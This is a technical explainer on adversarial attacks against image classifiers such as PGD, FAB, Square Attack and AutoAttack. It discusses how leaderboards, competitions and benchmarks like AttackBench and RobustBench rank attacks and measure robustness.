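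On two other adversarially trained MNIST networks, the interval attack produced error rates of 56.2% and 44.4%, compared with 39.2% and 34.4% for PGD given the same running time. For the challenge network, Wang and colleagues compare their attack's 11.6% with 7.2% for PGD, which overstates the advantage. A single run of PGD typically gives 7.2%, and the organisers had already reached 10.4% with 50 restarts. Tuned PGD later reached 11.8% with a very large budget, so the region-based slope wasn't necessary to reach that error rate.

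The bounds also take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training with interval attacks on a small MNIST network took 47 times as long as training with PGD to reach the same measured robustness. They expected the difference to grow with network size.

### Looking for the nearest mistake

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed radius, while FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's prediction. FAB succeeds on an image if that change fits within the radius, so one run of FAB gives the robust accuracy at every radius.

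At each step, FAB approximates the logits by linear functions and estimates how far away the boundary with each wrong class $l$ is. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the estimate is

$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components. If class $l$ trails by 2 and the denominator is 10, moving every pixel by 0.2 in the right direction should close the gap. FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and moves to that boundary, while staying as close to the original image as it can. Once the network makes a mistake, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, in search of a smaller change.

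Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same amount, so it doesn't affect FAB. On the network where PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy, FAB left 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

The challenge's CIFAR-10 network had no such problem, and there FAB and Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD both left 44.51% accuracy. Croce and Hein tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five $\ell_\infty$ radii each. With 100 restarts, FAB left 45.47% accuracy on average, against 46.07% for PGD, but in its worst case it left accuracy 17.1 points higher than the best attack did.

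### Square Attack

The fifth-placed attack on the final MNIST board uses no gradients at all. Square Attack is a black-box method that works from the network's output scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a simple random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each moving its pixels by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
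2. Pick a square at random and set its change to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with the same sign throughout (chosen separately for each colour in a colour image).
3. Keep the new image if it raises the CW loss, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

For the challenge, the squares started 25 pixels wide on a 28-pixel-wide image, and the schedule shrank them to about two by the end. Except where it is clipped at black or white, every pixel is always at the edge of its range, where successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually end up.

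Square Attack changes square patches of pixels, which suits networks whose filters each look at a small patch of the image. On an ordinary ImageNet network, it needed 73 forward passes on average with squares, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. Avoiding gradients does not by itself make an attack strong. SignHunter, another black-box attack, only reduced the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 91.47%, while Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%.

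Its dependence on scores is also a weakness. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a random positive factor. This doesn't change the network's answer, but the attacker can no longer tell whether a higher score came from the change to the image or from the factor. The defence would give no protection in a white-box challenge, because the attacker could read the logits before they are scaled.

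### Did the MNIST network learn to threshold its pixels?

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If a network first rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, an attacker with a radius of 0.3 could change the rounded values of only the grey pixels, those between 0.2 and 0.8, which lie mostly along the edges of the strokes. A black pixel could rise only to 0.3 and a white one could fall only to 0.7, so both would still round to their original values.

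There is good evidence that adversarial training produced something similar. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust MNIST network, they found that only a few filters contributed to the output, and that these acted as thresholds on single pixels. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) used an analysis of those filters to attack the secret network by adding the same amount to every pixel. The paper switched off the check on the radius, so its results can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

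Other researchers rounded the pixels deliberately. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), an ordinary network with rounded inputs kept at least 88.6% accuracy under a repeated version of FGSM, close to the challenge network's accuracy after four years of attacks. The comparison favours the rounded network because it faced a much weaker attack. But *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) also concluded that the Mądry group's network does "not much better than simple input binarization".

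Thresholds make gradients unhelpful. A filter with a threshold at 0.5 outputs zero for any pixel below that value. Raising a pixel from 0.3 to 0.6 would switch the filter on, but the gradient at 0.3 is zero, so PGD gets no signal through that filter. Square Attack can jump straight to 0.6 and check whether the loss rises. PGD can also get past the threshold if its random start lands above 0.5, which happens one time in six for a start between 0 and 0.6. This may need to happen at several pixels at once, which would explain why restarts helped so much on MNIST.

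The clearest sign of hidden adversarial examples appears under the $\ell_2$ norm, which allows large changes to a few pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues report the following accuracies for an MNIST network that the Mądry group trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| $\ell_2$ radius | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
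| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* found the same thing with a different attack. Gradient-based methods made the $\ell_\infty$-trained network look highly robust, but it was only slightly less vulnerable than an ordinary one.

At the challenge's $\ell_\infty$ radius, flat gradients slowed gradient-based attacks without stopping them. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, fooling the network on four more images than Square Attack, but it used 1.8 million gradient computations. Liu and Tsang's attack with quantised gradients used roughly 20,000 and fooled the network on seven fewer images than Square Attack. Square Attack's leaderboard rank is therefore partly due to its million forward passes. Its result still shows that an attacker could ignore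 this network's gradients and lose almost nothing, which wouldn't be true if the gradients were a reliable guide.

### The attacks at the top of the board

The three attacks with the lowest scores are also the ones we know least about. The 2018 paper on DAA predates Zheng's adaptive version. The promised paper on PCROS doesn't seem to have been published. There doesn't seem to be any published description of the Guided Local Attack either, and Mądry and colleagues' challenge page lists only its name, submitter, score and date.

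Without the code for PCROS and the Guided Local Attack, nobody can run them on another network to find out what explains their scores. The six-image gap between Adaptive DAA and the Guided Local Attack could have come from a better loss or search method, but also from more restarts or from merging the results of older attacks.

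## Does the ranking hold when compute is limited and the network changes?

An attack's rank on the MNIST or CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows how well it did on one network, with as much computation as the entrant chose to use. The rank is weaker evidence that the attack is good in general, because entrants could tune their losses, step sizes and restarts on the same 10,000 images used to score them. Settings that fool this network on ten more images may not help against another network.

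The order of attacks changes between networks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran the same attacks on eight CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255. One was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest class boundary. On a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, DeepFool was the weakest of four white-box attacks, leaving 56.5% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for FGSM and 48.3% for BIM (essentially PGD without the random start). On a network trained for certified robustness, DeepFool was the strongest of the four, leaving 32.9% accuracy compared with 34.3% for BIM.

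The ranking also depends on how much compute an attack gets. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD would have led the MNIST leaderboard with its largest budget, but with 5,000 gradient computations per image it would have finished behind every outside entry. To find out which attacks are good in general, an organiser has to limit compute and test on networks that the entrants haven't seen.

### A contest with 100 gradient computations per image

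A group at Tsinghua University and the security team at Alibaba limited compute and changed the network in a competition for the 2021 CVPR conference on computer vision. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that more than 1,600 teams took part. Teams submitted code instead of altered images, so the organisers could run each attack on any network and count the computation it used.

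An attack had to average fewer than 100 backward passes and fewer than 200 forward passes per image. Each backward pass also used one forward pass, so a single 100-step run of PGD took roughly the whole allowance. The attack could use only the network's logits and their gradients, and the whole submission had to finish within three hours on one GPU.

The competition had three stages:

1. Teams attacked 15 known networks, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, on 1,000 images from each dataset.
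2. The top 100 teams went on to 15 secret networks, with the same images and the same split between datasets.
3. The top 20 teams each chose two submissions, which the organisers ran on the same secret networks with 10,000 images from each dataset.

The radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The score of an attack $A$ was the share of images that the networks got wrong, averaged over the $m = 15$ networks:

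$$\text{Score}(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_k(A(x_i)) \neq y_i\big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the answer of network $k$, and $n$ is the number of test images for its dataset. A higher score is better, unlike on the challenge boards. The table gives each team's place among the final top six in brackets.

| Team | Known networks | Secret networks | Secret networks, 10,000 images |
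| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| green hand | 52.53 (1st) | 50.93 (1st) | 51.104 (1st) |
| UM-SIAT | 52.39 (3rd) | 50.65 (joint 3rd) | 50.961 (2nd) |
| S3L | 52.13 (5th) | 50.56 (5th) | 50.955 (3rd) |
| BorderLine | 52.40 (2nd) | 50.69 (2nd) | 50.895 (4th) |
| Kanra | 52.18 (4th) | 50.65 (joint 3rd) | 50.888 (5th) |
| BalaBala2020 | 51.89 (6th) | 50.55 (6th) | 50.887 (6th) |

The final scores cover 150,000 combinations of a network and an image. The gap between first and sixth place is 0.217 points, which is about 326 combinations, or 22 images per network. The gap between fifth and sixth place is one or two combinations.

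Replacing all 15 networks left the order of these six teams unchanged, except that Kanra drew level with UM-SIAT. The order changed more in the last stage, when the networks stayed the same and the number of images grew tenfold. S3L rose from fifth to third, and BorderLine fell from second to fourth. With 1,000 images, second and sixth place were only 21 network-image combinations apart, so the choice of images could easily have decided the order.

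The winner, green hand, came first in every stage, which is good evidence that its lead wasn't specific to a few networks. We can't tell from the results how often attacks overfit, because the table includes only the six teams whose attacks worked on the secret networks. A team that had tuned its attack too closely to the known networks would have dropped out. The organisers also used only adversarially trained networks with usable gradients and no randomness, so the secret networks resembled the known ones in the ways that matter most to an attack.

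### Where the leading teams spent their passes

The winning team ran up to 17 restarts of PGD from output-diversified starting points, with 10 to 60 steps each. Seventeen restarts take at least 170 gradient computations, well over the limit, but the limit applied to the average across images, so the team could use fewer computations on some images and more on others. It stopped attacking images whose loss stayed low, assuming they were too hard. Later restarts had more steps than early ones, and within each restart the step size shrank from the full radius to nearly zero.

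The third-placed team, S3L, estimated that about 50% of images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible on the adversarially trained networks it tested. The remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find, and the team thought these images would decide the contest.

Suppose an attack uses ten gradient computations on each easy image and 20 on each hopeless one before giving up. Averaged over all images, this takes 13 of the 100 computations allowed per image. The other 87 go to the remaining tenth of the images, which get 870 each. A team that could sort the images quickly thus had almost nine times the nominal budget for the images where more computation could change the result.

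S3L sorted the images by first running a five-step attack with a larger radius, for example twice the permitted one. If the attack failed, the team dropped the image. If it succeeded, the team clipped the changes back to the permitted radius and continued from there. An image with no adversarial example in the larger ball can't have one in the smaller ball, but a failed five-step attack doesn't prove that the larger ball contains none. S3L reports wrongly dropping only about one image in 10,000. The team presumably measured this against its own longer attacks, which might have missed the same adversarial examples.

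Dropping images that seem too hard to attack helps to win a contest that limits compute. It would be the wrong approach for measuring worst-case accuracy when there is compute to spare, because any adversarial examples that everybody has missed must be among those images.

BorderLine, in fourth place, published the score after each change to its attack on the known networks:

| Attack | Score | Gain |
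| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 46.18 | |
| With output-diversified starts | 51.76 | 5.58 |
| Also targeting wrong classes in turn | 52.09 | 0.33 |
| Also using momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps | 52.23 | 0.14 |
| Starts based on the logits of another real image | 52.40 | 0.17 |

Better starting points account for nine-tenths of the improvement. The team doesn't give the settings of its plain PGD run, so some of the gain could have come from restarts or step sizes. Part of it may also come from a few fragile networks. The 15 networks included the feature-scattering defence, on which Tashiro and colleagues' diversified restarts had lowered accuracy by 17 points more than ordinary restarts. A gain of that size on one network adds 1.1 points to an average over 15, five times the final gap between first and sixth place.

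UM-SIAT, the runner-up, built its attack around this difference between networks. The attack began with ten steps on a rescaled loss, then briefly targeted the three most promising wrong classes. If accuracy dropped sharply in the second phase, the attack treated the network as fragile and divided its remaining steps among nine wrong classes. Otherwise, it used them all on the untargeted loss. An attack can therefore adapt to a network it has never seen, as long as it stays within the compute budget.

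At least two ideas that did well in the single-network rankings also worked on other networks. Output-diversified starts had led both of the Mądry group's boards in early 2020, and five of the six teams used them or a variation on them. Attacks that targeted wrong classes had also led both boards, and several of the six teams' attacks did the same. Other leaders of the MNIST board would have struggled under the new rules. Square Attack had used a million forward passes per image there, 5,000 times the limit, and the Interval Attack needs access to the network's inner layers as well as its logits.

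### Scoring an attack against the best result of all attacks

The competition compared attacks at one radius per dataset. *AttackBench* compares them over all radii, by measuring how small a change each attack needs. According to its project site, it includes 20 distinct attacks in 102 implementations, because several software libraries contain their own version of the same attack. Cinà and colleagues ran these on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, but left the weaker implementations out of the ImageNet tests. Two of the nine had no defence.

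Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. *AttackBench* enforces this limit without changing the attack's code, by putting a wrapper around the network that counts the passes. Once the limit is reached, the wrapper returns a correct answer and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no more information about the network. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example the attack found, since some implementations return the last image they tried even when an earlier one was better.

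PGD and related attacks, unlike FAB, need a fixed radius, so *AttackBench* runs them at about ten radii. It doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper limit, then narrows the gap between them. The whole search must fit within the 2,000 passes, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each radius.

The score, called optimality, compares the attack with an imaginary best attack that takes the smallest successful change anyone found for each image. To compute it:

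1. Find the radius at which the best attack defeats every image, and call it the end point.
2. For each image that the network classified correctly at first, calculate how far below the end point the attack's smallest successful change was. Count zero if it wasn't below it.
3. Add these distances up, and divide by the same total for the best attack.

Cinà and colleagues define this using the areas under curves of accuracy against radius, which gives the same number. The invented example below has two attacks and four images. Its first four rows give the smallest successful change in units of 1/255.

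| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Image 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Total distance below 10 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| **Optimality** | **89.5%** | **84.2%** | **100%** |
| Accuracy left at a radius of 4 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy left at a radius of 6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Accuracy left at a radius of 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

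Attack B would rank first on a leaderboard at a radius of 4, A would rank first at 6, and the two would tie at 8. A ranks first on optimality, which combines all the radii. The "best" attack is only the best of those tested, so an attack that scores 100% may not have found the smallest possible change.

*AttackBench* averages each attack's optimality over the networks in a dataset. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10, the two highest-scoring attacks were versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The version that targets wrong classes scored 97.6, and the ordinary version scored 97.5. The scores on individual networks differ much more. The first three attacks in this table are the original implementations, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is from the AdvLib library.

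| CIFAR-10 network | Targeted APGD | APGD | FAB | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.7 | 61.0 |
| Certified training | 97.6 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 77.0 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 96.2 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 0.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.8 | 81.4 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| **Average** | **97.6** | **97.5** | **77.7** | **63.0** |

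FAB did well on four networks but failed almost completely on the fifth, which uses the k-winners-take-all defence. This defence switches off all but the largest signals in each layer, which makes the gradients unreliable. FAB still found adversarial examples for 97.4% of the images on that network, but they required far larger changes than those found by other attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on a different network.

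Even first place depends on which networks are included. Without the k-winners-take-all network, ordinary APGD would lead the targeted version by about 0.3 points. An average over five networks is more reliable than a result on one, but with only five, a single unusual defence can still change the ranking.

### One name, several attacks

*AttackBench* tests several implementations of each attack, so it also measures how much the code matters. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original APGD scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points at each radius, and the original starts from one. The extra restarts, which normally make an attack stronger, used up the 2,000 passes before the search could reach the smaller radii,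 so the attack produced larger changes than necessary.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored only 39.1 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while AdvLib's version scored 97.0. Under $\ell_2$, the scores were 36.2 and 95.9. But on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, the original was slightly ahead, with 97.5 against an average of 96.2 for AdvLib. The loss is a plausible cause of the reversal, since the original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. Cinà and colleagues don't report running either version with the other's loss, which would have settled whether the loss was the cause.

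Batch size can also affect an attack's ranking. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, which used batches of 128, the TorchAttacks library's version of APGD stopped after one forward pass and never computed a gradient. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the same implementation tied for first with a score of 98.5.

The failed run also shows that low optimality scores are hard to interpret. An attack that makes no changes should score 0, but this one scored 66.0 on the undefended network, higher than FGSM's 56.2, and the published definition of optimality doesn't explain why. The top scores are probably unaffected, because the leading attacks succeed on nearly every image.

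The benchmarked code for FAB and for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass would give the gradient of their difference. The extra pass matters only when compute is capped, because it leaves the attack fewer steps. Several implementations also crashed on particular inputs.

"APGD beats FAB" is therefore an incomplete claim without the code version, loss, number of restarts and computation allowed. Versions of APGD differed by as much as 65 points of optimality, while the two leading attacks differed by 0.1. Anyone who tests a new defence with a library's default attack faces the same problem, since a weak implementation makes the network look robust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises auditing an implementation before relying on it. A simple first check would be to run it on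 a network with a known result.

### Dividing the computation among several attacks

No attack in *AttackBench* matched the combined best result, which suggests using several attacks together. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *AttackBench*, points out that *AttackBench*'s equal cap for every attack doesn't show how to combine them. The attack with the second-highest score may defeat the same images as the first, while a lower-ranked one defeats different ones. Some attacks also stop improving after 100 or 200 passes, so giving them 1,000 wastes most of the computation.

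Scionis and colleagues instead fix a total budget and build a combination step by step, each time giving more passes to whichever attack or restart would raise average optimality most per extra pass. They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the smallest budget went mostly to versions of APGD adapted to look for the smallest change. Restarts took 45% of a budget of 4,000 passes and 73% of a budget of 12,000, so they became a better use of computation once each attack had completed a reasonably long first run. But tripling the budget raised average optimality on the 13 unseen networks only slightly, from 99.29% to 99.57%.

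The combinations performed about as well on unseen networks as on the networks used to choose them, with average optimality differing by no more than 0.4 points under each of the four norms tested. Here too, the unseen networks resembled the others, since Scionis and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same set of 30 robust networks. They warn that the method may be inaccurate for defences with unreliable gradients, because it includes only gradient-based attacks.

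They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, which stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so the number of passes it uses varies. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it averaged 192 passes per image on a network where it reduced accuracy to 0%, and 6,691 on one where it reduced accuracy to 67.8%.

With 12,000 passes, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 unseen networks. This comparison somewhat favours the combination, because the best result, which defines 100% optimality, comes from the same pool of attacks as the combination. AutoAttack works at a fixed radius, so Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten radii. Many of the differences in optimality were only one or two tenths of a point.

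AutoAttack did better than the combination at the standard radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It left lower accuracy on eight of the 13 networks, tied on four and left higher accuracy on one. On average, it left accuracy 0.2 points lower, or two images out of the 1,000 tested. The combination used its passes to find small changes at every radius, whereas AutoAttack used all of its computation on the one radius being tested.

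## How are networks ranked once the attack is fixed?

To rank networks fairly, an organiser needs an attack that works well on all of them without adjustment. PGD has to be tuned by hand, because the best step size and loss vary from network to network. The person tuning it usually also built the defence, and may not look very hard for better settings. Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow published guidelines could badly overestimate robustness. In 2020 they proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It runs four attacks, with the same settings for every network.

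### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, short for Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size for the whole run, makes no use of knowing how many steps it has, and carries on unchanged when the loss stops rising. APGD starts with long steps that search the whole ball and shortens them when they stop helping. A run of 100 steps goes as follows:

1. Start with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to move any pixel across its whole permitted range.
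2. At each step, find the point $z$ that an ordinary PGD step would reach. Then move by three quarters of the way to $z$ plus a quarter of the previous move, and project back into the ball.
3. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss hasn't improved since.
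4. After each halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The attack keeps its step size at the first check only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. The second test in stage 3 detects cycles in which the loss repeatedly rises for several steps and then drops, without exceeding its previous maximum. If every check halves the step size, the final step size is $\varepsilon/128$, or a sixteenth of a grey level at a radius of 8/255.

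The checks come at fixed fractions of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps keeps its steps long until at least step 220. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in longer runs but ends higher.

They compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on the 43 networks mentioned earlier. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the CW loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with unreliable gradients, where constant steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with CW, each a little under one point lower than with the strongest fixed-step version.

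### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Changing the loss made a larger difference than adjusting the step size. The CW loss avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

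$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. In the earlier example, the correct class has a logit of 40, the runner-up 10 and the rest 0, so the DLR loss is $-30/40 = -0.75$. Dividing every logit by 10 changes the CW loss from −30 to −3 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.75. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly and becomes positive once it misclassifies it.

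With the DLR loss, APGD left networks with 48.53% accuracy on average, 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy and 0.9 points lower than with CW. DLR was also less prone to bad failures, since on individual networks CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did and never more than 5 points lower.

AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

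The denominator has to change because the target might be the third-highest class. With the old denominator, the numerator would then always equal minus the denominator, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

The attack runs nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. Outside MNIST, it beat the untargeted version with five restarts on 35 of 36 networks, by 12.5 points in one case. On MNIST, it did worse on six of nine networks. Gowal and colleagues had already found the same difference between CIFAR-10 and MNIST with MultiTargeted.

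### Four attacks and nothing to tune

The other two attacks are Square Attack and a targeted version of FAB. For each attack, the last column shows the largest amount by which a network's accuracy under that attack exceeded its accuracy under the best of the four.

| Attack | Computation on an image that survives | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 89 points |
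| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 forward passes | 70 points |

Three of the four attacks failed almost completely on at least one network. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while targeted APGD and FAB both left 0%. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, are included mainly for networks on which APGD fails.

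A tester has nothing to tune in AutoAttack, because APGD chooses its own step sizes, the DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein fixed the number of steps and the few settings of FAB and Square Attack in advance. This prevents a tester from weakening the attack by accident, but AutoAttack also can't adapt to an unusual defence.

AutoAttack did well on the Mądry group's networks without any tuning. It left 44.04% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network, which is one more correctly classified image than MultiTargeted's leaderboard entry left. On the MNIST network it left 88.50%, which would have ranked just behind the second Interval Attack entry. Square Attack alone left 88.56% there, almost as low as the full AutoAttack, while neither version of APGD got below 90.57%.

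### What happened when one attack tested everyone's defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them published at major conferences in the preceding two years. For 48 of the 49 networks without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception was a network whose developers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps and reported accuracy 0.03 points lower than under AutoAttack.

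Retesting changed the networks' ranking as well as their scores. These are six of the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, in the order of their published scores.

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.3 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 40.0 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3.0 |
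| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |

The two networks with the highest published scores both had lower upper bounds on robustness than Mądry and colleagues' network from the 2017 challenge. Seven of the 25 networks in this group had higher published scores than that network but lower AutoAttack scores. Most of the defences that were better than it were variations on ordinary adversarial training, although a reader comparing published scores would have concluded that the field had moved well past that method.

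Croce and Hein also tested nine cases with random components, after changing the attacks to average over repeated passes and leaving out FAB. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### Which networks may enter

Croce and colleagues built *RobustBench* around AutoAttack, and accept only networks that AutoAttack can be expected to test properly. A network must meet three conditions:

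- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** Rounding the input, for example, makes them zero almost everywhere. An attacker would then need a search without gradients, which is usually weaker, or a workaround designed for that network.
- **It gives the same output every time.** If the answer to one image varies between runs, even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
- **It doesn't solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or very expensive.

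Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could discourage some lines of research. They argue that defences that break the rules mostly make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

Entrants must also have a public paper describing their method and share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a network with the entrants' own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

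The leaderboard gives each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if any further attack, by the organisers or anyone else, has defeated more images. A flag marks networks whose AutoAttack score may be unreliable. AutoAttack raises it when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and shouldn't defeat many images that the others didn't, so a larger drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

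The flag came from one case, a network with the k-winners-take-all defence. Its paper reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

### The order depends on the column

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a radius of 8/255 listed 98 robust networks and one ordinary network, which had 0% robust accuracy. The leaderboard sorts networks by their best known robust accuracy. The table shows the top seven and the one in 16th place. Most are WideResNets, a common architecture, and the two numbers in their names give their depth and width.

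| Network | AutoAttack | Place by AutoAttack | Best known | Place by best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 2 | 73.71% | 1 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 1 | 73.10% | 2 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% | 4 | 71.59% | 3 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 6 | 71.07% | 4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 7 | 70.69% | 5 |
| MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 70.08% | 8 | 69.71% | 6 |
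| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 3 | 68.94% | 7 |
| An older WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 5 | 64.20% | 16 |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers insert into a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations of the network's internal signals around their average. In the AutoAttack column, adding MeanSparse to the leading network raised accuracy by 1.57 points, and the modified network ranked first. The organisers' board also records a stronger attack, which ran both versions of APGD but replaced the MeanSparse operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The modified network misclassified at least 218 more images under that attack than under AutoAttack, which placed it below the network it was built from.

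The same thing happened each time someone added a part to a listed network and an attacker then designed an attack with that part in mind. The third row below comes from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Added part | Original network, best known | With the part, AutoAttack | With the part, best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
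| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Counting the successes of adversarial examples built on the original network along with AutoAttack's was enough to remove the apparent gain from the neural ODE block, which processes the signals by solving a differential equation. All four apparent gains disappeared, which leaves no evidence that the added parts made the networks more robust. This doesn't prove that they made the networks less robust, because each original network's score is also only an upper bound and might fall under a better attack.

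The warning flag missed most of these cases. The board appears to mark the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all networks as potentially unreliable, but neither of the MeanSparse ones. The flag depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed, so there is no warning if 5,000 forward passes aren't enough to find them.

### Where extra attacks change almost nothing

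The two columns differ for only 16 of the 98 robust networks. For 11 of these, the developers had run MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks with no unusual added parts. Ten of those scores fell by 0.01 to 0.06 points, or one to six images, and the eleventh fell by 0.13. On CIFAR-100, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered two ordinary networks' scores by 0.01 and 0.06.

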